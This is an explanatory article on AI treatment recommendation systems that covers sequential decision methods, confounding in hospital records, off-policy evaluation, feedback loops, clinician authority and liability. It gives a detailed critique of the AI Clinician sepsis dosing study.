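# AI recommendations for prescriptions and treatment: sequential decisions, physician authority and liability

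## Why advising on treatment is a different problem from diagnosis

A treatment recommendation system is software that proposes how to treat a patient, including which drug to give, at what dose, and when to start and stop it. Researchers have built such systems for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), diabetes, cancer, epilepsy, anaesthesia and mechanical ventilation. Some apply rules that experts wrote. Others learn from the records of past patients, often by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn how to act by maximising a total score over a sequence of decisions. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, searched the medical literature from 2014 to 2024 and selected 46 studies of reinforcement learning for individual or adaptive treatment. The work was concentrated in endocrinology,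 critical care, oncology and behavioural health, and it has grown sharply since 2020. Tests on patients have lagged well behind. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds many learned treatment rules but little evidence about what happens when clinicians use them.

Diagnostic software names a condition that the patient already has. If a program labels a photographed mole as melanoma, a biopsy can confirm or refute the label within days. Reference tests such as biopsies can be wrong, but the mole either is or isn't melanoma when it is photographed, and developers can collect a thousand photographs with biopsy results and count the program's mistakes.

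Nothing comparable exists for a treatment. Suppose a program recommends a drug for that melanoma and the patient is alive two years later. She might have lived just as long without the drug, or longer on another one. Statisticians call the outcome she would have under each possible course of treatment a potential outcome, and the worth of a recommendation lies in the difference between these outcomes. Her doctors see only one of them. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) points out that most of a person's potential outcomes are missing from any data set. A drug also changes the patient's condition, and with it the choices open to the doctor on the next ward round, so its worth depends partly on what people do later.

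### Decisions in sequence

The usual terms for describing treatment decisions come from reinforcement learning. The *state* is the information the system has about the patient when a decision is due, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs so far. The *action* is the treatment chosen at that point, and doing nothing counts as an action. The *reward* is a number that rates the outcome for the learning system, for instance 1 for survival and 0 for death. Choosing the reward requires judgement, since survival, side effects and cost can conflict. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. All of these terms simplify real care: a state is an imperfect record of a sick person, and, as Zhao notes, an "action" in a hospital database may be an order that no nurse carried out.

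Statisticians reached the same structure by a different route. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), the epidemiologist James Robins began to work out how to estimate the effects of treatments that vary over time. Murphy then proposed a method for estimating the best sequence of decisions from data. Both wrote about what statisticians now call a *dynamic treatment regime*, a policy in which each step of treatment depends on the patient's history and response so far. Treatment varies from person to person under the same set of rules, which are fixed before treatment begins.

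Murphy's motivating example was Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children, which sent counsellors on home visits. At the end of each semester, a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, with low scores indicating greater need. Families scoring 8 or less received 16 visits the next semester, those scoring 9 to 16 received 8, and those scoring higher received 4. The designers gave fewer visits to families with less need because they thought too many might make families dependent and drive them away. They had little to guide them in setting the cut-offs, and Murphy's method was meant to provide that guidance.

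The first choice in a sequence depends on choices that nobody has made yet, so the calculation starts at the end. At the last decision there is no future to worry about, and the best action is simply the one with the best expected outcome for a patient with that history. Once that is known for every history, each possible position at the last decision has a value. One can then step back to the decision before, and ask of each action where it is likely to lead and what those positions are worth. The general rule is

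Q(s, a) = immediate reward + expected value of the best next action

Here Q(s, a) is the quality of taking action *a* in state *s*, assuming every later decision is the best available. "Expected" means averaged over the states the patient might reach next, weighted by their probability. Murphy identifies the recursion as a finite-time version of an equation Richard Bellman published in 1957. In the statistical papers, the reward usually comes only at the end, as a final health outcome, so the immediate term is zero until the last step.

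A small invented example shows what the recursion changes. Drug A cures 60% of patients. When it fails, second-line treatment rescues 20% of the failures. Drug B cures only 50%, but second-line treatment rescues 60% of its failures, perhaps because B leaves the disease less resistant. A program that looks one step ahead compares 60% with 50% and ranks A first. The backward calculation begins with the failures. A patient whom A has failed has a 0.20 chance of cure, and a patient whom B has failed has a 0.60 chance. Counting a cure as a reward of 1:

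- Q(start, A) = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68
- Q(start, B) = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80

Starting with B cures 12 more patients in every hundred than starting with A, even though the one-step program correctly predicted that A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%.

The answer depends on two assumptions that matter for real systems. The first is that the state records which drug failed. Suppose that equal numbers of patients took each drug and the database records only "first treatment failed". The recursion then has to use the average rescue rate of about 42% for both groups, which gives A about 77% and B about 71%, so it selects the wrong drug even though the arithmetic is correct. The second assumption is that every patient whom the first drug fails goes on to the second line. If fewer than about 45% of them do, because the others die or become too ill, drug A is the better first choice.

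Metastatic melanoma is a real example of this problem. About half of these cancers carry a mutation in a gene called BRAF, and doctors can treat them either with tablets that block the mutated pathway or with immunotherapy. Atkins, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Combination Dabrafenib and Trametinib Versus Combination Nivolumab and Ipilimumab*, randomly assigned 265 patients to start with one or the other and to switch if the disease progressed. The two had similar response rates as first treatments, 46.0% for immunotherapy and 43.0% for the tablets. As second treatments, the tablets had a response rate of 47.8% after immunotherapy had failed, but immunotherapy had a response rate of only 29.6% after the tablets had failed. Estimated survival at two years was 71.8% for patients who began with immunotherapy and 51.5% for those who began with the tablets. In the early months, however, survival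 was higher among patients who began with the tablets, so a system that scored treatments over that period would have ranked the worse sequence first.

The trial matches the example of drugs A and B only loosely. Only 73 patients had entered the second step, all of them well enough to continue, and they were not chosen at random. Much of the advantage probably came from longer-lasting first responses. Of the 42 patients who responded to initial immunotherapy, 37 were still responding, while 19 of the 37 who responded to the tablets had progressed. The monitoring committee also stopped the trial early, when the test named in the protocol had not reached its threshold, although later follow-up supports the decision. A review, *Current Molecular-Targeted Therapies in Melanoma and Their Mechanism of Resistance* (2026), gives five-year survival as 63.3% against 33.9%. The worry that some patients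 would never reach the second line proved justified. Of the 115 patients with progression and available data, 60 (52%) crossed over, and most of the others died within six months.

Atkins and colleagues randomised only the first choice. *A case study of SMART attributes* explains that a trial confined to one decision cannot detect delayed effects or interactions between treatments. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, can detect them because it randomises patients again at later decision points. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2026) describes a two-stage version of I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial. Patients receive one treatment first, those who do not go on to surgery receive a second, and rescue therapy follows. Such trials give the clearest evidence about a treatment regime, but they are slow, and most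 treatment recommendation systems learn from data that cost less to collect.

### Learning from records, and confounding

The cheaper source of data is the record of what doctors did and what happened next. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) describes Q-learning, the standard way to run the backward recursion on such data. The analyst starts with the last decision and fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the patient's history and treatment. The analyst then predicts each patient's outcome under the best last treatment, whatever the patient actually got, and uses that prediction as the outcome in a regression for the decision before. The process repeats back to the first decision. However, a straight-line model that is right for the last decision can be badly wrong for the one before it, because picking the better of two treatments puts a kink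 in the relationship between the patient's history and the predicted outcome.

A deeper problem is *confounding*, the distortion that arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and doctors tend to reserve the high dose of a drug for the severely ill.

| | Deaths on high dose | Deaths on low dose |
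|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Within each row, the high dose saves lives. If all 1,000 patients had received it, 225 would have died, compared with 300 on the low dose. But the high dose looks almost twice as deadly in the totals, so a system that learned from the totals would recommend the low dose to everyone.

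The solution is to compare similar patients, which is possible only if the database contains whatever the doctors were responding to. Murphy describes a case in which patients on high and low treatment have the same recorded history but differ in some way that nobody wrote down. For example, a doctor may have raised the dose because the patient looked grey. Adding more records of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. Statisticians therefore have to assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, meaning that, given the recorded history, the choice of treatment carries no further information about how the patient would fare under any given treatment. Randomisation makes this assumption true by design, but ordinary hospital records cannot confirm it.

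Learning from records also requires that doctors sometimes made each of the choices under comparison, a condition called positivity. If they had given every severely ill patient the high dose, the records would contain no low-dose outcomes for those patients, and any estimate of them would be extrapolation. Murphy's method therefore searches only among treatments that patients with the same history received in the data. This restriction makes it harder to discover better care than doctors already give, since the most novel recommendations have the fewest precedents. The same conditions apply to off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform.

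Sequences of decisions add another problem, which prompted Robins's work. In a study of factory workers, illness makes people leave their jobs, which ends an exposure that may have caused the illness. Robins's 1986 paper showed that standard analyses could then underestimate the harm of the exposure whether or not they adjusted for job status. With a new method, Robins reanalysed deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found an effect on overall and lung cancer mortality that the standard methods had missed. Blood pressure in intensive care behaves like job status because it responds to the last dose, guides the next one and predicts death. Ignoring it leaves the confounding in place, but simply holding it constant removes part of the earlier dose's effect from the estimate. Robins's solution, the G-computation formula, works forward one decision at a time and averages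 over the conditions that each treatment tends to produce.

The learned regime is therefore only as good as the assumptions behind it, some of which are easy to overlook. The basic set-up that Wang and Tom present assumes that every patient faces decisions at the same times and that nobody dies or drops out before the end, conditions very different from those in an intensive care unit.

### When an accurate forecast gives harmful advice

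These difficulties remain even when software makes no claim about treatment and only forecasts an outcome, such as the risk of death, for doctors to act on. Once a hospital ties an action to the forecast, it has adopted a treatment policy. Developers can check whether the forecast is accurate, but its accuracy does not show whether the policy is good.

The best-known case, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), dates from the mid-1990s. A large project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, with the aim of admitting high-risk patients and treating the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died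 than to a random patient who survived; 0.5 is no better than chance.) But a program that produced readable rules had learned the odd rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked. Sending them home because a model classed them as low-risk would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. The project's researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and worried more about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. They avoided the harm they foresaw by never using the networks on patients, and chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

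Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of readable model to 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. It again showed the asthma effect, along with apparent benefits of chronic lung disease and of a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same origin. In slides from a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. That seems right, because an insurer wants to know how patients fare under present care. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs a different prediction, of how patients would fare if their care changed.

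*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that monitoring a model in use may not catch such a mistake. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy among patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better forecast. Fast-growing tumours have the worse forecast but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the people whom the treatment helped.

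A hypothetical example shows why the model's score does not fall. Half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. While the hospital treats everyone, the forecast separates a group with 70% survival from one with 40%, and its AUC is about 0.65. Once the hospital stops treating patients with fast tumours, twenty more of every hundred of them die within six months. The survival rates are then 70% and 20%, so the AUC rises to about 0.75 and the quality report shows an improvement.

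A second result in the same paper concerns calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. When a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the event. If a model is well calibrated on past patients and remains so after doctors start to act on it, then either their decisions did not change or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated once doctors use it. The proofs cover a deliberately simple situation, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does in hospitals. The paper's simulations suggest that it can occur without extreme treatment effects.

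*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples of how acting on a forecast can distort, in opposite directions, the data used to retrain or evaluate a model. In the first, a model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and their hospital offers artificial lung support only above 10%. The patients go without support and die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, the forecast falls to 0% and stays there even if the technology has improved. In the second, a warning of dangerously low blood pressure prompts doctors to give fluids and steroids. The pressure never drops, so the warning is counted as a false alarm, and the hospital may switch off a model that was helping.

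*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate the outcome under a named treatment rather than under whatever doctors happen to do. That is a better target, but estimating it still depends on the assumption about unmeasured confounders. The strongest evidence comes from cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to some hospitals or care teams at random and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design as the best test of whether a model is safe to use.

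### Four degrees of machine authority

Such a trial tests the algorithm and the clinicians together, because clinicians accept, alter, delay or ignore the algorithm's recommendations. Zhao calls this combination a joint policy and argues that human oversight is not simply present or absent. We can distinguish four arrangements by what happens when the clinician does nothing.

| Degree of authority | How a new dose reaches the patient | If the clinician does nothing |
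|---|---|---|
| Advice | The clinician considers the proposal and writes the order | The proposed dose never reaches the patient |
| Advice that applies unless stopped | The software prepares the order, which takes effect after a set time unless the clinician cancels it | The proposed dose goes ahead |
| Action within limits set by a clinician | The clinician sets a target and a permitted range, and the software adjusts the dose inside it | The dose goes on changing inside the range |
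| Action reviewed afterwards | The software issues the order, and a clinician examines it later | The patient has the dose, and nobody has checked it |

*Final authority* is the power to accept, change or refuse a recommendation before it takes effect. When the AI only advises, the clinician has this authority and must exercise it for every recommendation. When recommendations take effect unless the clinician stops them, the clinician still formally has it, but on a busy night shift a recommendation can take effect because the clinician had no time to consider it. A clinician who sets dose limits in advance exercises it once for all doses within those limits. A clinician who only reviews decisions afterwards has no final authority over each one, but the review can limit the harm and prevent a repetition.

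The distinctions matter for safety because people tend to defer to machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to rejecting it. It can undo the protection that software seems to offer when it only gives advice, since a physician who approves every recommendation provides little check on it. For the same reason, the four degrees do not reliably rank systems by danger. Software that may change a dose by 5% within a range set by a careful physician could well be safer than software that gives unrestricted advice to a tired one. Zhao suggests requiring stronger evidence the more immediately an action takes effect and the harder it is to reverse, which is more useful than asking whether a human is involved.

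If a person could have stopped a harmful treatment and did not, a court may consider whether that was *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. A patient who sues a physician for negligence generally has to prove that the physician owed them a duty, failed to meet it, and injured them as a result.

The *standard of care* is the care a reasonably competent clinician would give in the circumstances, and courts use it to judge negligence. It requires competence, not the best conceivable treatment, so a bad outcome alone does not prove that the physician fell below it. Causation is difficult to prove because the court has to decide how the patient would have fared on the treatment she did not get.

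## The AI Clinician: learning sepsis doses from hospital records

The AI Clinician was a research system that learned doses of two sepsis treatments from the records of American intensive care patients. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, reported that the treatments the system selected had a higher value on average than those chosen by human clinicians. Most later work on sepsis has copied its set-up. Its critics found problems that also affect many other systems trained on hospital records.

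In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and tissues get too little oxygen. Antibiotics treat the infection, while intravenous fluids and vasopressors support the circulation. Fluids add volume to the bloodstream. Vasopressors, such as noradrenaline (norepinephrine), tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure almost at once. Doctors usually aim for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg.

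Both treatments can do harm, and doctors disagree about how to balance them. A long-standing recommendation for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, is to start with 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg person. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections to giving everyone this volume. Many patients with septic shock have overly relaxed blood vessels rather than too little fluid, and the excess can swell their tissues and impair the delivery of oxygen. Each dose also changes what the patient needs four hours later, so the problem suits reinforcement learning.

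### From 17,083 admissions to a dosing policy

The researchers used records of adults admitted to intensive care with sepsis from two American databases. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, which holds records from a Boston teaching hospital, and 79,073 admissions, from 128 units, from a database belonging to Philips, a medical device maker. They built the system on 13,666 of the Boston admissions, used the other 3,417 to choose among versions of it, and kept the Philips records for a final test.

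For each admission, the researchers collected up to 72 hours of data around the estimated onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps, which gave at most 18 decisions per patient. The data covered 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. Within each step, they averaged heart rate readings and added up quantities such as urine output.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group became a state, and the system treated all patients in the same state as identical. Two more states represented discharge and death.

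Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 combinations. For each treatment, one level was zero and the other four were divided at the quartiles of the doses that doctors had actually given. The top fluid level began at 530 mL in four hours. The researchers converted every vasopressor to an equivalent dose of noradrenaline, so the system could not advise when to add a second drug. A later study of vasopressin examined that question.

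Next, they counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination. If doctors had given one combination 100 times in a certain state and 30 of those patients had moved to a second state, the probability of that transition was 0.30. The researchers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system could choose only among treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. They assigned a reward of 100 if a patient lived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. Rewards lost 1% of their value for each step of delay.

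The Q recursion described earlier requires these probabilities and rewards, but it also requires a last decision to start from. This model has no last decision, because a patient can move among the 750 states and return to an earlier one. The researchers therefore used policy iteration, which starts with a random policy and calculates the value of each state under it. The method then switches each state to the action with the highest Q, recalculates the values, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. It produces 750 recommended dose combinations, one for each state.

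Clustering depends partly on chance, so the researchers built 500 versions of the model, each from a different clustering. They estimated the value of each version's policy on the 3,417 Boston admissions they had set aside, and chose the version with the highest lower confidence limit. On the Philips records, the median estimated value of the chosen policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' own treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had given them 17% of the time.

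The researchers also found that doctors had given very nearly the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and it rose as the gap widened in either direction. Imperial College London, which led the work, announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That total combines both databases, but the policy came from fewer than 14,000 admissions.

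### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

No patient had received the AI Clinician's treatment, so both of its main results came from records of what doctors had done. The estimated values came from *off-policy evaluation*, in a form called importance sampling. The idea is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and to see how they fared. Since some treatment sequences are rarer in the records than they would be under the new policy, each patient gets a weight:

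weight = product over all steps of [probability of the dose under the new policy ÷ probability of that dose under the doctors]

The policy's estimated value is then the weighted average of the outcomes. A policy that always gives the same dose in a given state assigns that dose a probability of 1 and every other dose a probability of 0, so a patient's record gets zero weight if the dose actually given differs from the policy's even once.

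Suppose three patients each have two treatment decisions, and their doctors make the choice the policy recommends both times. For patients like the first two, doctors make the recommended choice about 70% of the time at each decision, so each of these patients has a weight of 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7), or about 2. For patients like the third, doctors make it only 25% of the time, which gives a weight of 1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.25) = 16. The first two patients die and the third survives. On the scale from −100 (death) to 100 (survival), the policy's estimated value is (16 × 100 − 2 × 100 − 2 × 100) ÷ 20 = 60, although two of the three patients died. If the third had also died, the estimate would have been −100.

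The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting. The usual formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the three patients, this is 400 ÷ 264, or about 1.5. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) applies this formula to sepsis.

The shortage becomes severe when sequences are long. If the policy and the doctors have an independent 80% chance of agreeing at each step, their chance of agreeing at all 18 steps is 0.8^18, or about 1.8%.

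| Agreement at each step | Records that match over 4 steps | Records that match over 18 steps | Matches among 17,000 records of 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 40% | about 6,750 |
| 90% | 66% | 15% | about 2,550 |
| 80% | 41% | 1.8% | about 300 |
| 70% | 24% | 0.16% | about 28 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.0004% | fewer than 1 |

The two middle columns also show a bias. At 80% agreement, a patient with four decisions is about 23 times as likely to match at every one as a patient with 18. The remaining sample is therefore mostly people with short records, who differ from those who spent three days in intensive care.

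Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues measured the effect on the Boston data in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They trained a policy much like the AI Clinician's, with four-hour steps, 750 states and the same grid of 25 actions, and set aside 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole data set. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients, because treatment varies so much between doctors.

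More records would not necessarily help. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (2023), a review of such studies, points out that patients in an additional database may not have received the treatment under study either. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to current practice or offer the doctor several acceptable doses, since more past patients would then have received treatment that matches the policy.

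Komorowski and colleagues knew of the problem, because three of them, including Komorowski, had co-written the Gottesman paper, which came out five months before their own. To avoid weights of zero, they evaluated a softened policy that gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the others the remaining 1%. This keeps every record in the calculation, but if the 1% is shared equally among 24 other doses, each has a probability of only about 0.0004. Each time the clinician's dose differs from the recommended one, the record's weight falls to about 1/2,400 of what it would have been had they matched.

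The AI Clinician's reported score also looks too good when converted into deaths. With the 1% discount, a survivor with 14 steps of data, roughly the Boston average, counts as about 87 points, and a patient who dies counts as minus 87. The clinicians' score of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of Philips patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2% died. Even if the matching records were only four steps long, mortality would be about 6%. The researchers wrote that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed, and they described the benefits of a small reduction in mortality. A better balance of two old treatments seems very unlikely to prevent most sepsis deaths, so much of the difference between 56.9 and 84.5 probably comes from the estimation method.

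Gottesman and colleagues had a similar result with another kind of estimate, made by simulating patients from the learned transition probabilities. Their policy's estimated value was about 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that nobody died. They also compared policies using two weighted estimators. The learned policy scored better than the doctors with one, but this advantage disappeared with the other.

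### When giving no treatment scores well

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed that Komorowski and colleagues had also estimated the value of a policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 versions in the original results, this policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues concluded that either the model or the evaluation method had to be at fault.

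Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that the only patients who match a no-drug policy are those who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients, so the policy's score can't show what would happen if treatment were withheld from everyone else. Gottesman and colleagues had already found this effect and explained it the same way. Komorowski and colleagues also argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because the system recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, whereas it would have recommended no drugs if it had merely learned to imitate the healthy patients.

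That answers one version of the objection, but patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy may still have been healthier than average in some other way, as the short stays in Gottesman and colleagues' sample suggest. Jeter and colleagues described how this could happen. If doctors treat a very sick patient aggressively and the patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have chosen a different treatment. A policy can therefore improve its score by departing from doctors' choices in the hardest cases. Importance sampling was not used to train the AI Clinician, which learned from the transition probabilities, but it was used to choose the final version from 500 candidates and could have favoured one with this fault.

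The reply included a new analysis meant to show that the recommendations were not eccentric. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of decisions in the training data matched the recommended action. This gives some reassurance that the recommendations in those states were not doses doctors almost never gave. But 5% is low for a method that needs doctors' decisions to match the recommendations over successive steps, and in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors chose the recommended dose 5% of the time or less.

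In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also reported checking the transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average length of stay also matched closely. However, this tests predictions only when treatment stays the same, and the pneumonia models that treated asthma as protective were also accurate under that condition.

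The finding that mortality was lowest where doses matched has a different weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for their own learned policy and got the same U shape. They then did the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the curves of all three policies were indistinguishable.

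The no-treatment curve arises because the gap between zero and the actual dose is the actual dose, which tends to be higher in sicker patients. The other two curves resemble it because most doses are small and a few are very large, so three of the grid's four non-zero levels lie close to zero on the scale of the graph. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation looks almost the same as no treatment. The association between matching doses and survival therefore provides no evidence that a policy is good.

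Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the graph used each patient's average gap, so someone who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Jeter and colleagues had also pointed out that patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly double the mortality in the Boston data, but no higher mortality in the Philips data. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the small Boston test set and partly to uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful.

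### Strange advice and its causes

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure, which no doctor would do. Almost all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many of them die. Because the records contain hardly any patients that ill who went untreated, an algorithm can rate minimal treatment, which was almost never tried, above aggressive treatment, which often preceded death. The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions guarded against this error.

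A second experiment restricted the algorithm to deciding when to put a patient on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend for patients it identified as needing help. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared. A treatment system's advice thus depends on which treatments its designers included, and the AI Clinician's options did not include antibiotics or ventilation.

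Its definition of a state may be equally fragile. Gottesman and colleagues clustered the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point, and learned a policy each time. On average, the four later policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices, so a doctor would usually have received different advice for the same patient depending on which policy was used. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

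Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. They published one patient's treatment course, in which blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period and their version of the system recommended no treatment. The example is striking but weak evidence against the original, because they had selected 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, 40% of whom died, and had used hourly steps. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single chosen case. They also found it odd that the doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor, and wrote that "external factors" probably explained it. That guess is reasonable, but such factors would be unmeasured confounders, and similar information could be missing from any of the records from which the AI Clinician learned.

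The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues thought that a system rewarded only for survival could not learn that vasopressors are meant to raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improved short-term measurements had sometimes reduced long-term survival. Survival seems the right goal for patients, but it gives the system only one outcome for up to 18 decisions, which makes it difficult to tell which of them helped.

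*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) reports a less visible fault in a newer policy. Gross trained the policy in ICU-Sepsis, a simulation that other researchers had built from about 17,000 Boston records using the AI Clinician's design. The policy achieved the highest survival possible in the simulation. Gross then tested which inputs affected its choices and found that it relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. Such a policy could fail with patients whose earlier doctors had different dosing habits, and this problem could not be detected from its survival score.

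### Four-hour steps and the order of events

A vasopressor acts within minutes, much faster than the four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues described a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor starts a vasopressor, all within one step. Suppose the hourly readings are 75, 50, 74 and 77 mmHg, and the doctor starts the drug just after the second. The average is 69, which is above the usual target, so the record shows a patient with acceptable blood pressure on a vasopressor. The system may then learn to give vasopressors to such patients. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the speed of events.

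Shorter time steps track the patient's condition more closely but make the policy harder to evaluate. Over 72 hours, hourly steps produce 72 decisions, compared with 18 for four-hour steps. For 1.8% of records to match the policy at every step, doctors would have to agree with it almost 95% of the time at each step, instead of 80%.

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 Boston stays. Policies with different time steps would normally be tested on different data, so they translated each policy's doses to evaluate all four policies on every version of the data. Survival earned 100 points and death none, and the doctors scored 94.09. On hourly data, the selected one-hour and two-hour policies scored 95.82 and 96.26, while the eight-hour policy scored 93.33. These policies used a fixed statistical model of the doctors' behaviour, which proved more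 stable than a neural network. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall.

The advantage is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the one-hour policy on hourly data ran from 93.47 to 97.90, which includes the doctors' score. On four-hour data, the one-, two- and four-hour policies scored almost the same, at 94.87, 94.87 and 94.92. In a test set of about 2,750 stays, the effective sample size rose with the length of the time step, as expected, from about 48 for the one-hour policy on hourly data to 162 for the four-hour policy on four-hour data and 306 for the eight-hour policy on eight-hour data. Sun and Tang also note that the learned policies distributed doses very differently from doctors, which may limit their clinical use.

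Besides choosing the length of a step, the designer must decide which measurements to pair with each dose. If both come from the same four hours, some of the measurements will have been taken after the dose and will reflect its effects. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper *Off by a beat*, this misalignment led to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states and affects over 80% of existing studies. *Off by a beat* proposes shifting the data by one step, so that the system uses measurements from one period to choose the dose for the next. Sun and Tang arranged their data this way.

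Shifting also has a drawback. For the patient whose pressure fell to 50, it pairs the vasopressor that the doctor started after 9 a.m. with readings from 4 to 8 a.m., when the pressure was normal. The fall in pressure that prompted the doctor to start the drug is now in the same period as the drug, so it looks like the drug's effect. A system could learn from this record that vasopressors cause low blood pressure.

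Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often such reversals occur in data from intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for glucose readings followed by a change in the insulin rate. Dividing the data into fixed time steps reversed the apparent order of the two in over 70% of cases where both fell within the same step. Longer steps made the reversals more common. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate decisions into one.

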